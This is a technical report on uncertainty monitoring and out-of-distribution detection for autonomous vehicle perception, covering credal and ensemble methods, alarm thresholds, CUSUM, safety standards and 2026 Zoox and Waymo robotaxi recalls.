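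The baseline ensemble replaces all the predictions by a single bell curve. Its centre is the average of the networks' centres $\mu_r$, and its variance is

$$\sigma_{\text{ens}}^2 = \frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \sigma_r^2 + \frac{1}{R-1}\sum_{r=1}^{R} (\mu_r - \mu_{\text{ens}})^2,$$

where $R$ is the number of networks. Caprio and colleagues say that the union is wider than the ensemble's region, but this depends on how the networks disagree. Suppose two networks predict a car's sideways position with the same centre but standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.5 metres. The union is then 1.6 metres wide and the ensemble's region 1.2 metres. If the networks instead expect the car one metre to the left and one metre to the right, each with a standard deviation of 0.2 metres, the union consists of two strips with a total width of 1.3 metres. The ensemble's region is 4.7 metres wide and centred where neither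 network expects the car.

The data came from a simulator for F1Tenth, a racing series for small autonomous cars. The cars followed the centre, left, right or fastest line around a track. In the familiar condition, training and test paths came from the same mix of lines. In the OOD condition, the networks trained on the centre, left and right lines and predicted paths on the fastest line, which curves more. This is covariate shift, because the paths change while the car and the track stay the same.

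*Credal Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023) reports coverage, the percentage of cases in which the predicted region contained the true position. The table shows the results for three target levels. One-step coverage counts each moment separately, while whole-path coverage counts a path only if the predicted region contained the true position at every moment.

| Condition | Method | Target 90% | Target 95% | Target 99% |
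|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar, one step | Ensemble | 96.2 | 98.0 | 99.2 |
| Familiar, one step | Credal | 99.2 | 99.5 | 99.7 |
| Familiar, whole path | Ensemble | 63.8 | 82.6 | 93.7 |
| Familiar, whole path | Credal | 91.4 | 94.8 | 97.9 |
| OOD, one step | Ensemble | 91.9 | 95.0 | 98.0 |
| OOD, one step | Credal | 97.9 | 98.8 | 99.5 |
| OOD, whole path | Ensemble | 53.2 | 70.3 | 86.0 |
| OOD, whole path | Credal | 82.5 | 88.4 | 94.3 |

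The credal method had higher coverage at every level, and its advantage was largest for whole paths. But it covered only 82.5% of paths on the unfamiliar racing line, at a target of 90%. The guarantee applies only to the distributions in the credal set, and all the networks had been trained on gentler curves. In the paper's example, their predictions run straighter than the car's actual path through the bend, and taking the union of the predictions doesn't correct a mistake that every network makes.

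Coverage alone cannot show which method is better, because a region that contains the whole track always covers the path but is of little use to a planner. At a target of 90%, the credal method's one-step coverage on familiar lines was 99.2%, so its regions were larger than necessary to meet the target on those lines. The paper does not report their size. An engineer could also set a higher target for the ensemble. At a target of 99%, the ensemble covered 86.0% of the OOD paths, which is between the credal method's results at targets of 90% and 95%. Comparing the size of the regions at equal coverage would be more useful.

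Higher coverage also doesn't always lead to better control. Caprio and colleagues tested the same two methods in a simulated artificial pancreas, which chooses insulin doses from predicted blood sugar, but they did not use the predicted paths to drive a car. With different random seeds and a target of 90%, the credal method spent 5.8% more time at unsafe blood sugar levels than the ensemble. At 95% it spent 5.5% less, and at 99% it spent 0.6% less.

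The experiment tests only whether the regions still contain the path after a shift. It does not test whether their size would show that the car is on an unfamiliar line, so it does not measure OOD detection either.

### Combining beliefs from several sensors

The race car's random-set classifier uses only the camera, and Manchingal and colleagues plan to extend their work to object detectors that combine camera, LiDAR and radar. Belief masses offer a way to do this through Dempster's rule, part of the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. If two sensors assign masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ to groups of classes, the combined mass of a group $A$ is

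$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-\kappa} \sum_{B \cap C = A} m_1(B)\, m_2(C), \qquad \kappa = \sum_{B \cap C = \emptyset} m_1(B)\, m_2(C).$$

Each pair of groups adds its mass to the set of classes the two groups share. The conflict $\kappa$ is the total mass of the pairs that share no classes, and dividing by $1 - \kappa$ redistributes that mass among the other pairs.

Suppose a camera assigns 0.6 to "pedestrian" and the remaining 0.4, which represents ignorance, to the set of all classes. The LiDAR cannot distinguish pedestrians from cyclists, so it assigns 0.7 to "pedestrian or cyclist" and 0.3 to the set of all classes. These assignments don't conflict, and combining them gives 0.6 for "pedestrian", 0.28 for "pedestrian or cyclist" and 0.12 for all classes. The lower probability that the object is a pedestrian or a cyclist rises to 0.88, from 0.6 with the camera alone and 0.7 with the LiDAR alone.

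When sensors contradict each other, the rule can give absurd results, as the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose the camera assigns 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "debris", and the LiDAR assigns 0.99 to "cyclist" and 0.01 to "debris". The rule gives debris a combined mass of 1 because it is the only class the two sensors share, even though each gave it only 0.01. The conflict $\kappa$ is 0.9999, so a monitor could treat a high $\kappa$ as a warning and not use the combined result. This check would not catch an object that both sensors mislabel in the same way.

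Dempster's rule also assumes that the sensors provide independent evidence. Thick smoke can degrade a camera and a LiDAR at the same time, and the rule would then count their related errors as separate confirmations.

### What the three studies leave untested

Existing data could answer some of the open questions about the race car. Running the plain network, the Bayesian network and an ensemble on the 268 confusing images would give an AUROC for each, and the random-set network could also be scored by the width of its credal set. Replaying the camera recordings from both courses through the plain network would show where its entropy would have slowed the car. If the car would have slowed in the same places, the random-set output added little to the speed control.

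These studies did not test how a credal score responds to a mattress or a deer in a real camera image, or to a pedestrian in snow. They also did not measure the rate of false alarms over many hours of ordinary driving. Answering these questions requires new experiments, because both courses were closed tracks marked by cones, the ROAD study relied on human annotations, and the path predictions came from a simulator.

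## What should the vehicle do when the uncertainty score is high?

When the uncertainty score is high, the vehicle should usually begin with a mild response, such as slowing down, and brake hard only if further evidence points to a hazard. Unknown hazards are so rare that even a good detector raises far more false alarms than true ones. Engineers can remove many of the false alarms by combining evidence from several frames and by ignoring objects away from the vehicle's path, but these steps add delay or cause the vehicle to miss some hazards. The experimental evidence is limited to a study of recorded traffic with artificially altered paths, a simulator experiment and some timing tests.

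### Why most alarms are false

A camera running at 10 frames a second records 360,000 frames in ten hours. Suppose 20 of them, or two seconds of driving, show an unknown hazard such as a mattress in the lane. A detector that catches 95% of hazardous frames and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary ones raises 19 true alarms and about 3,600 false ones. About one alarm in 200 is correct, and the vehicle gets a false alarm every ten seconds on average.

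If $\pi$ is the share of frames that show a hazard, $t$ the share of those that the detector catches and $f$ the share of ordinary frames that it flags, the chance that an alarm is right is

$$\frac{t\,\pi}{t\,\pi + f\,(1-\pi)}.$$

Catching every hazardous frame instead of 95% of them would hardly change this, because it would add only one true alarm, compared with 3,600 false ones. For half of the alarms to be true, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about one in 19,000 ordinary frames.

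A false-alarm rate of 1% per frame is also optimistic. If the detector scores 50 objects in every frame and wrongly flags 1% of them, with independent errors, 39% of ordinary frames will contain at least one false alarm. Scoring two million pixels separately makes the problem worse, so a segmentation monitor needs a rule such as ignoring flagged regions below a minimum size.

### Waiting for several frames

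The simplest remedy is to act only if the alarm persists. If false alarms in successive frames were independent, three in a row would have a probability of one in a million and occur less than once in ten hours. The detector would still almost certainly flag the mattress three times in a row during its two seconds in view. Waiting for the third frame delays the response by 0.2 seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 2.8 metres.

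However, false alarms are unlikely to be independent, because an odd shadow or a strangely shaped bush stays in view for several frames and looks much the same in each. If false alarms come in runs of ten frames, the 3,600 false alarms form 360 runs, and a rule that requires three in a row removes none of those runs, though it does reduce the number of separate decisions. Misses can persist too, because an ensemble that confidently labels the mattress as road in one frame will probably do so in the next.

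### Adding up evidence with CUSUM

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a more flexible way to combine frames. It keeps a running total $W_t$, which rises when a new measurement $\epsilon_t$ is more typical of unfamiliar conditions than of familiar ones, and falls otherwise:

$$W_t = \max\!\left(0,\; W_{t-1} + \log\frac{g(\epsilon_t)}{f(\epsilon_t)}\right).$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are the probability distributions of the measurement before and after the change to unfamiliar conditions. The monitor raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold $b$. Because the total never falls below zero, hours of ordinary driving do not delay the alarm when a new hazard appears.

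For the detector in the example, a flagged frame adds $\ln(0.95/0.01)$, or 4.55, to the total, and an unflagged frame subtracts 2.99. With a threshold of 12.8, three flagged frames in a row trigger the alarm. If the detector flags two frames, misses the third and flags the next two, the total reaches 15.2 and triggers the alarm at the fifth frame, while a rule requiring three flagged frames in a row would trigger it at the sixth at the earliest.

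In *Building Real-time Awareness of Out-of-distribution in Trajectory Prediction for Autonomous Vehicles*, Guo, Banerjee and colleagues (2024) applied CUSUM to the errors of networks that forecast the paths of other road users. They created unfamiliar scenes by slightly altering one past position of a vehicle in recordings from three traffic datasets. The altered motion was still physically plausible but misled the networks. One network's average error on the ApolloScape dataset rose from 1.68 to 4.15 metres.

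The table compares detection delays on ApolloScape, with thresholds set so that every method had the same average time to a false alarm. The z-score measures how far the latest error lies from a moving average, and the chi-square test compares a window of errors with the expected pattern.

| Method | Delay (samples) |
|---|---|
| CUSUM, full error distributions known | 3 |
| CUSUM, only mean and variance known after the change | 5 |
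| CUSUM, only mean and variance known before and after | 8 |
| Z-score | 15 |
| Chi-square | 50 |

A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. In theory, a threshold of $b$ limits false alarms to an average of one per $e^b$ samples, and the delay grows roughly in proportion to $b$. In one example, Guo and colleagues used a threshold of 7 and detected the change after 14 samples. That threshold guarantees only that false alarms are at least 1,097 samples apart on average, which is less than two minutes at ten samples a second. Raising it to 12.8 would extend the guarantee to ten hours, with less than twice the delay. However, the theory assumes that samples are independent, so ten similar frames of one shadow would count as ten separate pieces of evidence.

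The reported delays also do not appear to include the time needed to measure forecast errors. A vehicle can measure the error in a forecast path only after seeing where the other road user went, which takes six frames in the ApolloScape set-up and 25 in the set-up for NGSIM, a set of motorway recordings. Applying CUSUM to an uncertainty score would avoid this wait, because the score is available as soon as the network has processed the frame, but the study did not test this.

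CUSUM also needs some idea of what unfamiliar conditions look like. When nothing is known about the errors after the change, Guo and colleagues assume that they keep the same distribution but increase by a fixed amount $\kappa$. If the errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$ and actually increase by $\eta$, the total changes after each sample by an average of

$$\frac{\kappa\,(\eta - \kappa/2)}{\sigma^2}.$$

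After a change, the CUSUM statistic tends to rise only if the assumed increase is less than twice the real one. In one test with a real increase of 2.5, CUSUM detected the change when it assumed an increase of 1 but failed when it assumed 5 or 10. An engineer should therefore assume the smallest increase worth detecting.

### Ignoring objects away from the path

A sofa on the pavement may be unfamiliar without mattering to the vehicle. If only a tenth of the 360 runs of false alarms lie in the vehicle's path, ignoring the others still leaves 36 in ten hours for one mattress, or about one every 17 minutes.

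The monitored area has to include places from which something could enter the vehicle's path, since a deer beside the road may step out. A monitor that checks only pixels labelled "road" will also ignore a mattress on the road if the segmentation network does not label it as road, because the mattress then leaves a hole in the road area. Filling in the outline of the road, as Yan and Elger do, avoids this for objects that the road surrounds.

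### Conformal thresholds

Engineers can choose an alarm threshold with a guaranteed false-alarm rate by a method called conformal calibration. They score $n$ familiar inputs that the network did not see in training, sort the scores from lowest to highest, and use the score at position

$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

as the threshold, where $\alpha$ is the permitted false-alarm rate. With 999 inputs and a rate of 1%, this is the 990th score. If a new familiar input comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only if it takes one of the top ten places, so the chance of a false alarm is at most 1%.

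The guarantee holds for any network and any score distribution, provided that the new input is exchangeable with the calibration inputs, meaning that their order carries no information. Covariate shift breaks exchangeability. If engineers calibrate on dry roads and snow raises the scores of ordinary scenes, the detector might flag 30% of frames instead of 1%, which is three false alarms a second. A separate threshold for snow would help only if the engineers had collected snowy recordings and the vehicle could tell which threshold to use.

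Even without a shift, the false-alarm rate is an average. A detector could wrongly flag 0.5% of frames by day and 5.5% at night, and still meet a 1% limit if a tenth of the driving is at night. The guarantee also does not cover missed hazards. A random score would satisfy it while catching only 1% of hazardous frames.

Very low false-alarm rates require a lot of calibration data. Limiting false alarms to one in 19,000, for example, requires at least 18,999 calibration inputs. A camera records that many frames in 32 minutes, but neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so the guarantee would require frames from many separate drives. Hofman and colleagues mention that other researchers use conformal prediction to build credal sets with a similar guarantee. Those guarantees are also unreliable for unfamiliar inputs, because they depend on new data resembling the calibration data.

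### Matching the response to the evidence

A response is worth making if the harm it prevents, multiplied by the chance that the alarm is right, exceeds the harm it causes. If one alarm in 200 is right, the collision prevented must be more than 200 times as harmful as an unnecessary response. Slowing slightly may meet that condition, but emergency braking probably doesn't, because every unnecessary stop risks a collision from behind. Guo and colleagues describe that danger in a scene where a car ahead swerves slightly around debris, the network predicts a lane change, and the vehicle brakes suddenly.

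Slowing from 50 to 40 km/h shortens the braking distance by 36%, because that distance grows with the square of the speed. It also lets the camera capture more frames before the vehicle reaches the object. But if the vehicle slowed for three seconds at each of the 3,600 false alarms, it would spend 30% of the ten-hour drive below its normal speed. If it slowed only for the 36 runs that remain after filtering, it would spend less than two minutes below that speed. The race car reduced its speed in steps as entropy rose, which is reasonable when the drawbacks of caution also increase in steps.

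Keeping more distance from the vehicle ahead helps if the network may have misjudged that vehicle, or if the vehicle is hiding something on the road, but it doesn't help with a mattress already in the open lane.

Another sensor can provide evidence to justify a stronger response. LiDAR may detect a solid object in the lane even if no network can classify it, and the vehicle can steer around the object without classifying it. Requiring both sensors to detect an object before the vehicle brakes reduces false alarms, but the vehicle then won't brake for an object that either sensor misses. Both may fail in thick smoke, so it is only weak evidence of a clear road if neither detects an object.

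Remote help is too slow for a hazard the vehicle will reach in two seconds, because a person must first look at the images and understand the scene. It works better for a vehicle that has already slowed or stopped and cannot decide how to continue. Guo and colleagues propose handing control to a human driver, who would also be short of time.

Stopping is the natural choice when perception is too poor for the vehicle to continue at any speed. Where it stops matters, because a car stopped in a motorway lane is itself a hazard. A high score that persists across the whole image is a much stronger reason to stop than an alarm about a single object.

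### Does a driving agent benefit from knowing?

Engineers could give the uncertainty information to a driving agent and let it learn how to respond, instead of writing the rules themselves. Grabowsky, Mütze and colleagues tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator (*Does Knowledge About Perceptual Uncertainty Help an Agent in Automated Driving?*, 2025). The agent had to drive 150 metres along a straight road as fast as possible without hitting the cars ahead, which braked periodically. It could accelerate and brake but not steer.

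The agent received a small segmentation image of the road from above. To make its perception unreliable, the researchers removed cars from the image while leaving them on the road. The informed agent also received four inputs identifying the exact kind of error, such as the car directly ahead being invisible. No real uncertainty score gives such precise information, so these were favourable conditions for testing whether the information helps.

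Three agents trained with reinforcement learning, which means they learned by trial and error to increase a reward. One trained with correct images. The other two trained with changing errors in the images, and only one of them received the extra inputs. The table shows results from 60 test drives per agent with changing errors, except for the last row, which comes from separate tests with correct images.

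| | Trained on correct images | Trained with errors, uninformed | Trained with errors, informed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finished the route | 0% | 58% | 33% |
| Average distance driven | 53 m | 133 m | 116 m |
| Share of actions that were braking | 22% | 70% | 57% |
| Average gap to the car ahead | 23 m | 38 m | 29 m |
| Finished with correct images | 85% | 70% | 60% |

Training with errors clearly made the agent more careful. Telling it about the errors made it faster, with about a third more distance covered per time step, but its completion rate fell by 25 percentage points and its reward by 16%. Grabowsky and colleagues conclude that the informed agent generally completes its task faster while accounting for risks. Their results support the claim about speed, but hardly the one about risk. A collision ends a drive early, so shorter drives are not necessarily a sign of success.

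The informed agent adapted to the kind of error. In one drive, it moved to within 10 to 15 metres of the car ahead when informed that only the car behind was invisible, and fell back when a car ahead was missing from the image. When all other cars were invisible throughout, the informed agent braked 83% of the time and drove 80 metres, while the uninformed agent braked 95% of the time and drove 46 metres. In those tests, the informed agent never finished the route, and the uninformed agent finished only once in 60 drives.

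Extra information cannot make the best possible policy worse, because an agent can ignore it. The lower success rate therefore probably reflects how well this agent learned. Each agent trained for two million time steps, and the results seem to come from one training run per agent, so another run could rank the agents differently.

The reward may also have discouraged caution. The agent lost 50 points for either a collision or running out of time, and earned three to five points for each metre of progress, with more for early progress. An agent that stopped safely until time ran out therefore scored no higher than one that covered the same distance and crashed. To learn when to stop, an agent needs a much larger penalty for a crash than for a delay.

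### Can the vehicle compute the score in time?

At ten frames a second, the vehicle must process each frame within 0.1 seconds to keep up. A single network that takes 0.03 seconds is fast enough, but an ensemble of five such networks takes 0.15 seconds if they run one after another. Running them in parallel requires more hardware.

Monte Carlo dropout requires a similar amount of computation, since it usually needs 10 to 50 passes for a reasonably accurate estimate. Wang, Zhao and Cheng (2024), in *A Fast Uncertainty Estimation Method for Autonomous Driving Perception*, reduced the computation for YOLOv5s, a common object detector. They ran the main part of the network once and repeated only the final detection layers, with different units or weights set to zero each time. If the main part took 80% of the computation in a full pass, ten samples would require as much as 2.8 full passes instead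 of ten.

Timing curves for up to 22 samples show that the method is faster than ordinary Monte Carlo dropout. A test on 297 road images with rain, snow, fog or glare measured only the accuracy of the detections, not whether the uncertainty estimates identified errors or unknown objects. All samples share the same internal features, so they may also share mistakes about an unfamiliar object.

Decalibration takes less computation to obtain a credal set because it needs only one network. In tests by Hofman and colleagues with small CIFAR-10 images and data-centre graphics processors, inference took 1.50 seconds, compared with 11.4 seconds for a credal wrapper around ten networks, and training took 36 minutes instead of six hours. However, detection was weaker and depended heavily on the likelihood threshold $\alpha$. Lowering $\alpha$ from 0.95 to 0.8 reduced AUROC against house numbers from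 88.5% to 74.4%, and at 0.4 it was 30.3%, worse than guessing.

Segmentation requires a credal score for every pixel. A 2048 by 1024 image has about 2.1 million pixels, so at ten frames a second the vehicle has to compute 21 million scores every second, or one every 48 nanoseconds. Wang and colleagues' way of computing the entropy difference is impractical at that rate because a general-purpose solver has to find both the highest and the lowest entropy for every prediction.

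The simple upper bound on maximum mean imprecision needs only the lower probabilities, so the computer can keep only the smallest probability found so far for each class and update it as each network finishes. With 19 classes and two bytes per number, this takes about 80 megabytes, however many networks the ensemble has.

Engineers could also compute scores at a lower resolution. Combining blocks of four by four pixels would reduce the number of scores to about 131,000 per frame, but a distant pedestrian 12 pixels tall would then be only three blocks tall. Alternatively, they could run a single network first and use its score to choose which parts of the image the ensemble examines. That would save time on ordinary road, but the ensemble might never examine an object that the first network confidently mislabels.

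The random-set network on the race car shows that a network with a credal output can run during a real drive, but it made one prediction per image rather than one per pixel. The published timings for the credal wrapper, CreDRO and decalibration come from image classification, so they do not show that a vehicle's own computer can calculate a credal score for every pixel as fast as the camera supplies images.

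## What can an uncertainty monitor contribute to the safety of vehicles on the road?

An uncertainty monitor can help a vehicle detect some situations that its perception system was not built for, and can give the operator a record of them. It cannot ensure that the vehicle responds safely. One of three robotaxi recalls from 2026 followed an incident in which a driverless taxi detected flood water and drove into it anyway. Another concerned smoke that the software may fail to detect. The third concerned vehicles that entered construction zones because they did not recognise the zones, gave other hazards priority, or both. None of the three recall reports mentions an uncertainty score, so they are evidence of which failures occur on the road, but not of how many a monitor would catch.

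### What standards and regulations require

A perception network may label a deer as a car even when no sensor is broken and the code has no errors. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards like this, where a system works as designed but is not good enough for the situation. It sorts driving scenarios by whether developers know about them and whether they are hazardous. Developers have to reduce the risk from known hazardous scenarios and look for unknown ones, both in testing and after release.

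ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies to AI components in road vehicles. Under it, developers derive the component's safety requirements from those for the whole vehicle, show that their data suit those requirements, and keep checking the component once it is in use. UL 4600, an American standard, covers the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle is acceptably safe.

These standards leave the choice of technique to the developer. A developer could follow them without estimating uncertainty at all, and one that used a credal classifier would still have to show that the classifier reduces a particular risk.

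Two regulations on automated driving require vehicles to detect some unfamiliar conditions, but neither prescribes an uncertainty score for doing so. UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane while the driver attends to something else. Such a system must recognise when it can no longer cope, ask the driver to take over, and stop the car if the driver does not respond. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426 covers fully automated vehicles, which must recognise the limits of their operational design domain (the conditions they were designed to handle) and reach a safe state if they exceed those limits.

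In the United States, manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) acts on defects afterwards. According to Transport Topics' *Zoox recalls robotaxis after navigation issues through smoke*, the agency aims to finalise competency standards for automated vehicles before the current presidential term ends.

California requires a permit for autonomous vehicles, and rules approved in 2026 require applicants to provide a structured safety case covering hardware, software and operations. California Insider's *California Approves Rules Allowing Automakers to Test, Deploy Heavy-Duty Autonomous Vehicles* also reports that local emergency officials will be able to order vehicles out of an emergency area electronically. Such an order works even if the vehicle's cameras cannot interpret the scene, but an official has to send it first.

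### What a monitor could support in a safety case

Hodge and colleagues describe how a safety case for a machine-learning component develops. Engineers work out how the component could contribute to a hazard, turn that into requirements, and collect evidence that the component meets them. Independent testers check it on data that were unavailable during training. After release, the system has to keep logging anything that would invalidate the safety case, because the environment changes over the vehicle's lifetime.

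OOD detection has a place in this process because every safety claim depends on stated conditions. If engineers have shown that a pedestrian detector is safe in rain up to a certain intensity, the claim no longer applies in heavier rain, so the system must detect when the rain exceeds that limit. The table lists four claims that a monitor might support and the evidence each would need.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
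|---|---|
| The vehicle notices when it leaves its design domain | Detection and false-alarm rates for each limit, such as rain intensity |
| The monitor catches perception errors on rare inputs inside the domain | Share of errors caught on rare cases that nobody used to train the network or set the threshold |
| The response to an alarm reduces risk | Tests of the whole vehicle, including delays and harm from unnecessary responses |
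| The operator learns when the safety case no longer holds | Logs of alarms, and a search for incidents in which no alarm occurred |

Research on credal methods is relevant mainly to the claim about perception errors, and only indirectly, because most of its detection tests use small photographs. The claim about leaving the design domain is meaningless for fully automated vehicles, whose domain is the whole world. Their developers can't excuse a failure as outside the domain, so every unfamiliar input falls under the claim about rare inputs.

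Rare conditions also make the evidence hard to collect. Suppose a monitor misses a share $p$ of smoke scenes. The chance that it passes $n$ independent tests without a miss is

$$(1-p)^n.$$

To show with 95% confidence that the monitor's miss rate $p$ on smoke scenes is below 1%, testers need 299 smoke scenes without a miss. If $p$ were 1%, the chance of that result would be just under 5%. Allowing one miss raises the number of scenes to 473. Hundreds of frames from one drive past one fire would count as little more than one test.

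Safety engineers often combine imperfect protections and multiply their failure rates. If perception mislabels one hazard in 100 and a monitor misses one in 20, one hazard in 2,000 goes undetected, provided the two fail independently. But a monitor built from the same network or training data will tend to miss the hazards that perception gets wrong. If it misses half of those, one hazard in 200 goes undetected, and a safety case that treats an ensemble's disagreement as independent protection would understate the risk tenfold.

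The vehicle's response to an alarm matters as much as the detection. If a monitor raises an alarm in 90% of the situations that would otherwise end in a collision, and the vehicle's response prevents the collision in half of those, together they prevent 45% of the collisions. Improving detection to 100% would raise this only to 50%.

### Three recalls from 2026

When a company recalls a vehicle in the United States, it has to describe the defect in a report that NHTSA publishes. Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, reported the smoke problem in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026). Alphabet's Waymo reported problems on flooded roads in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) and in construction zones in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The companies left the cause field blank in all three reports, so the last row of the table relies on their descriptions of the defects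 and events.

| | Zoox, smoke | Waymo, floods | Waymo, construction zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of report | 16 July (amended) | 6 May | 2 July (amended) |
| Vehicles | 105 | 3,791 | 3,871 |
| Defect | May not detect and respond to heavy smoke | May slow but not stop after detecting a flooded lane | May enter a motorway construction zone and drive at speed |
| Remedy in the report | Software update, 15 July | Limits on where and when vehicles drive; final remedy in development | Software update, complete by 29 June |
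| Kind of failure | Probably unrecognised, but not fully disclosed | Recognised and handled badly | Unrecognised in some cases, undisclosed in others |

#### Smoke over a fire scene

On 20 June, an empty Zoox vehicle encountered heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene. The Next Web's *Amazon’s Zoox recalls 105 robotaxis after one drove into heavy smoke* places the incident in Las Vegas. Nobody had closed the road with cones. The vehicle drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. A remote operator guided it as it reversed, and firefighters then coned off two of the three lanes. Nobody was hurt.

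Although the incident looks like covariate shift, the vehicle may have made an error on a known condition rather than met one that was absent from its training data. Zoox described its update as an enhancement of an existing ability to detect heavy smoke, so its engineers had already thought of that condition. The hard braking indicates that the vehicle eventually reacted to something, but Zoox did not say what.

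We don't know whether an uncertainty score would have risen in time. If every member of an ensemble had classified the smoke as open road with high confidence, the ensemble would have raised no alarm. Zoox could check by replaying its recordings of the incident through a monitor whose threshold was fixed beforehand, although one incident is only a single test. It could also run the same monitor on ordinary drives to count false alarms.

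Before the update was ready, Zoox strengthened its existing measures for keeping vehicles away from active fires. These measures help once the company knows about a fire, but a vehicle that arrives earlier must rely on its own sensors. The problem extends beyond Zoox. The Star's *Zoox recalls self-driving cars because they may not detect smoke* (2026) reports that NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison wrote in a letter to operators that the agency had documented several cases of robotaxis driving into active emergency scenes.

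#### Water that the vehicle detected

On 20 April, an empty Waymo vehicle in San Antonio reached a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road. It detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, according to The Washington Times (2026).

A better detector of unfamiliar inputs would have added little here, because the vehicle had already identified the hazard. It needed a better rule for what to do next. Slowing down helps only if the vehicle uses the extra time to decide whether to stop.

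On the day of the incident, Waymo introduced weather-related limits and changed its maps to keep vehicles away from roads that were likely to flood. In its reply to the filing, NHTSA noted that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and required an amended report. Engadget's *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck* (2026) reports that, despite these limits, a Waymo vehicle later drove into a flooded street in Atlanta, after which the company paused its service there.

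CBS News' *Bay Area Waymo robotaxi service suspended amid storm, flooding* describes one Waymo vehicle blocking a flooded junction and another sitting disabled on a flooded road during heavy rain in San Francisco on 18 November. It is unclear whether the water or the vehicles' software stopped them. A monitor that made vehicles stop at the edge of every flood would reduce the danger of their being swept away but increase the number of blocked roads. A safety case would have to weigh both effects, especially where ambulances need to get through.

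#### Cones and closure signs

The construction-zone report lists thirteen entries into closed areas. In Phoenix, one vehicle on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs that they did not recognise. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven vehicles drove between cones into closed lanes on 18 May. Waymo attributed the Bay Area entries to misplaced priorities "and/or" a failure to recognise the zone, so it is unclear how many of those seven vehicles recognised it.

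Closure signs are familiar objects, and every road network has construction zones. If a vehicle overlooks one, the cause is more likely to be too few training examples of that layout or an error in training, both within the design domain. An uncertainty monitor might respond to a poorly covered layout, but it would not help if the planner had recognised the zone and prioritised another hazard.

Waymo's update is meant to improve recognition and change the priorities. It also makes the vehicle slow down when the software detects that it "may be in a construction zone". Nothing else in the three reports comes as close to acting on uncertainty, though Waymo did not explain how the software decides that a zone is possible. A credal classifier could make this decision using its upper probability. If three networks gave "construction zone" probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.6, the average would be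 0.3 and the upper probability would be 0.6, the highest of the three. A rule that slows the vehicle above 0.5 would act on the upper probability but not on the average. It would also slow the vehicle whenever a single network wrongly gave a probability above 0.5.

An uncertainty monitor might also help protect the rest of a fleet. Vehicles that run the same software tend to make the same mistake at the same place, as the five in Phoenix and the seven in the Bay Area apparently did. If the first vehicle to enter a closed area had sent an alarm, the operator could have kept the others away, even if the alarm came too late for that vehicle. The alarm can be much slower than a braking decision, so a person has time to check the images before closing a road to the fleet. However, this works only if the first vehicle's monitor detects something unusual.

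### Did the remedies work?

Waymo resumed motorway driving on 25 June. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred its vehicles from the state's motorways. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that three Waymo vehicles had entered an active construction zone near Burlingame, and that another had tried to pass police cars that were deliberately slowing traffic. The DMV pointed out that Waymo had already taken corrective action after the incidents in May. To regain access, Waymo must provide evidence that its vehicles can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that the company also stopped driving on motorways in other states.

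The November incidents show that the update was not sufficient. It may still have helped, but Waymo has not disclosed how many construction zones its vehicles passed correctly before and after it. On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, one concerning closed motorway lanes and the other concerning police officers directing traffic. They cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles, according to *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026).

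The recall over police directions followed a collision in which a vehicle obeyed an officer and then something temporarily blocked its view of the officer. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed the update for this problem on 6 November but was still working on the one for closed lanes. The vehicle had evidently recognised the officer's signal, but it also needed to keep track of the officer's presence while the view was blocked. An uncertainty score computed separately for each frame might have fallen during that time, because the remaining scene was an ordinary junction.

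An earlier recall, over school buses, also concerned a situation that vehicles had recognised. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's description of vehicles that stopped, or began to stop, for a bus with flashing lights and then moved off too soon. Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs* reports that NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether the remedy had worked, because most of the known incidents happened after Waymo had installed it. A company that adds an uncertainty monitor as a remedy would also be judged by whether the incidents continued, and not only by the monitor's results on old recordings.

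One recall does involve confidence directly. In April 2025, a Zoox vehicle in Las Vegas hit a car that had approached its lane from a driveway and then stopped. Zoox updated 270 vehicles to correct an "inaccurately confident prediction", as quoted by The Verge Today. The other vehicle was an ordinary car, so the problem was overconfidence about what a familiar object would do next. Better uncertainty estimates for path prediction are meant to address such errors, while a monitor for unknown objects would probably not have flagged the car.

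### What operators have disclosed

Operators have disclosed more about what they do in difficult conditions than about how their vehicles recognise them. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo pauses service ahead of San Francisco storms* (2026) reports that Waymo suspended its Bay Area service before storms forecast for late November and wrote in its blog that "operating responsibly means knowing when to stay off the roads". The company based this decision on a weather forecast, so the vehicles did not need to detect that the conditions were unfamiliar. For hazards known a day ahead, this is simpler and probably more reliable than an uncertainty score, but it does not help with sudden hazards, such as a mattress that fell off a trailer a minute ago.

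The recall reports contain the most detailed public accounts of these failures, but the companies wrote them, and outsiders cannot check the analysis behind them. Zoox stated that its review found only one event of this kind, but not how many smoke scenes its vehicles had encountered. The failure rate could be one in two or one in a thousand, which would lead to very different conclusions about the software. The count also depends on how Zoox searched its records. A search for hard braking would have missed vehicles that drove through thinner smoke without reacting.

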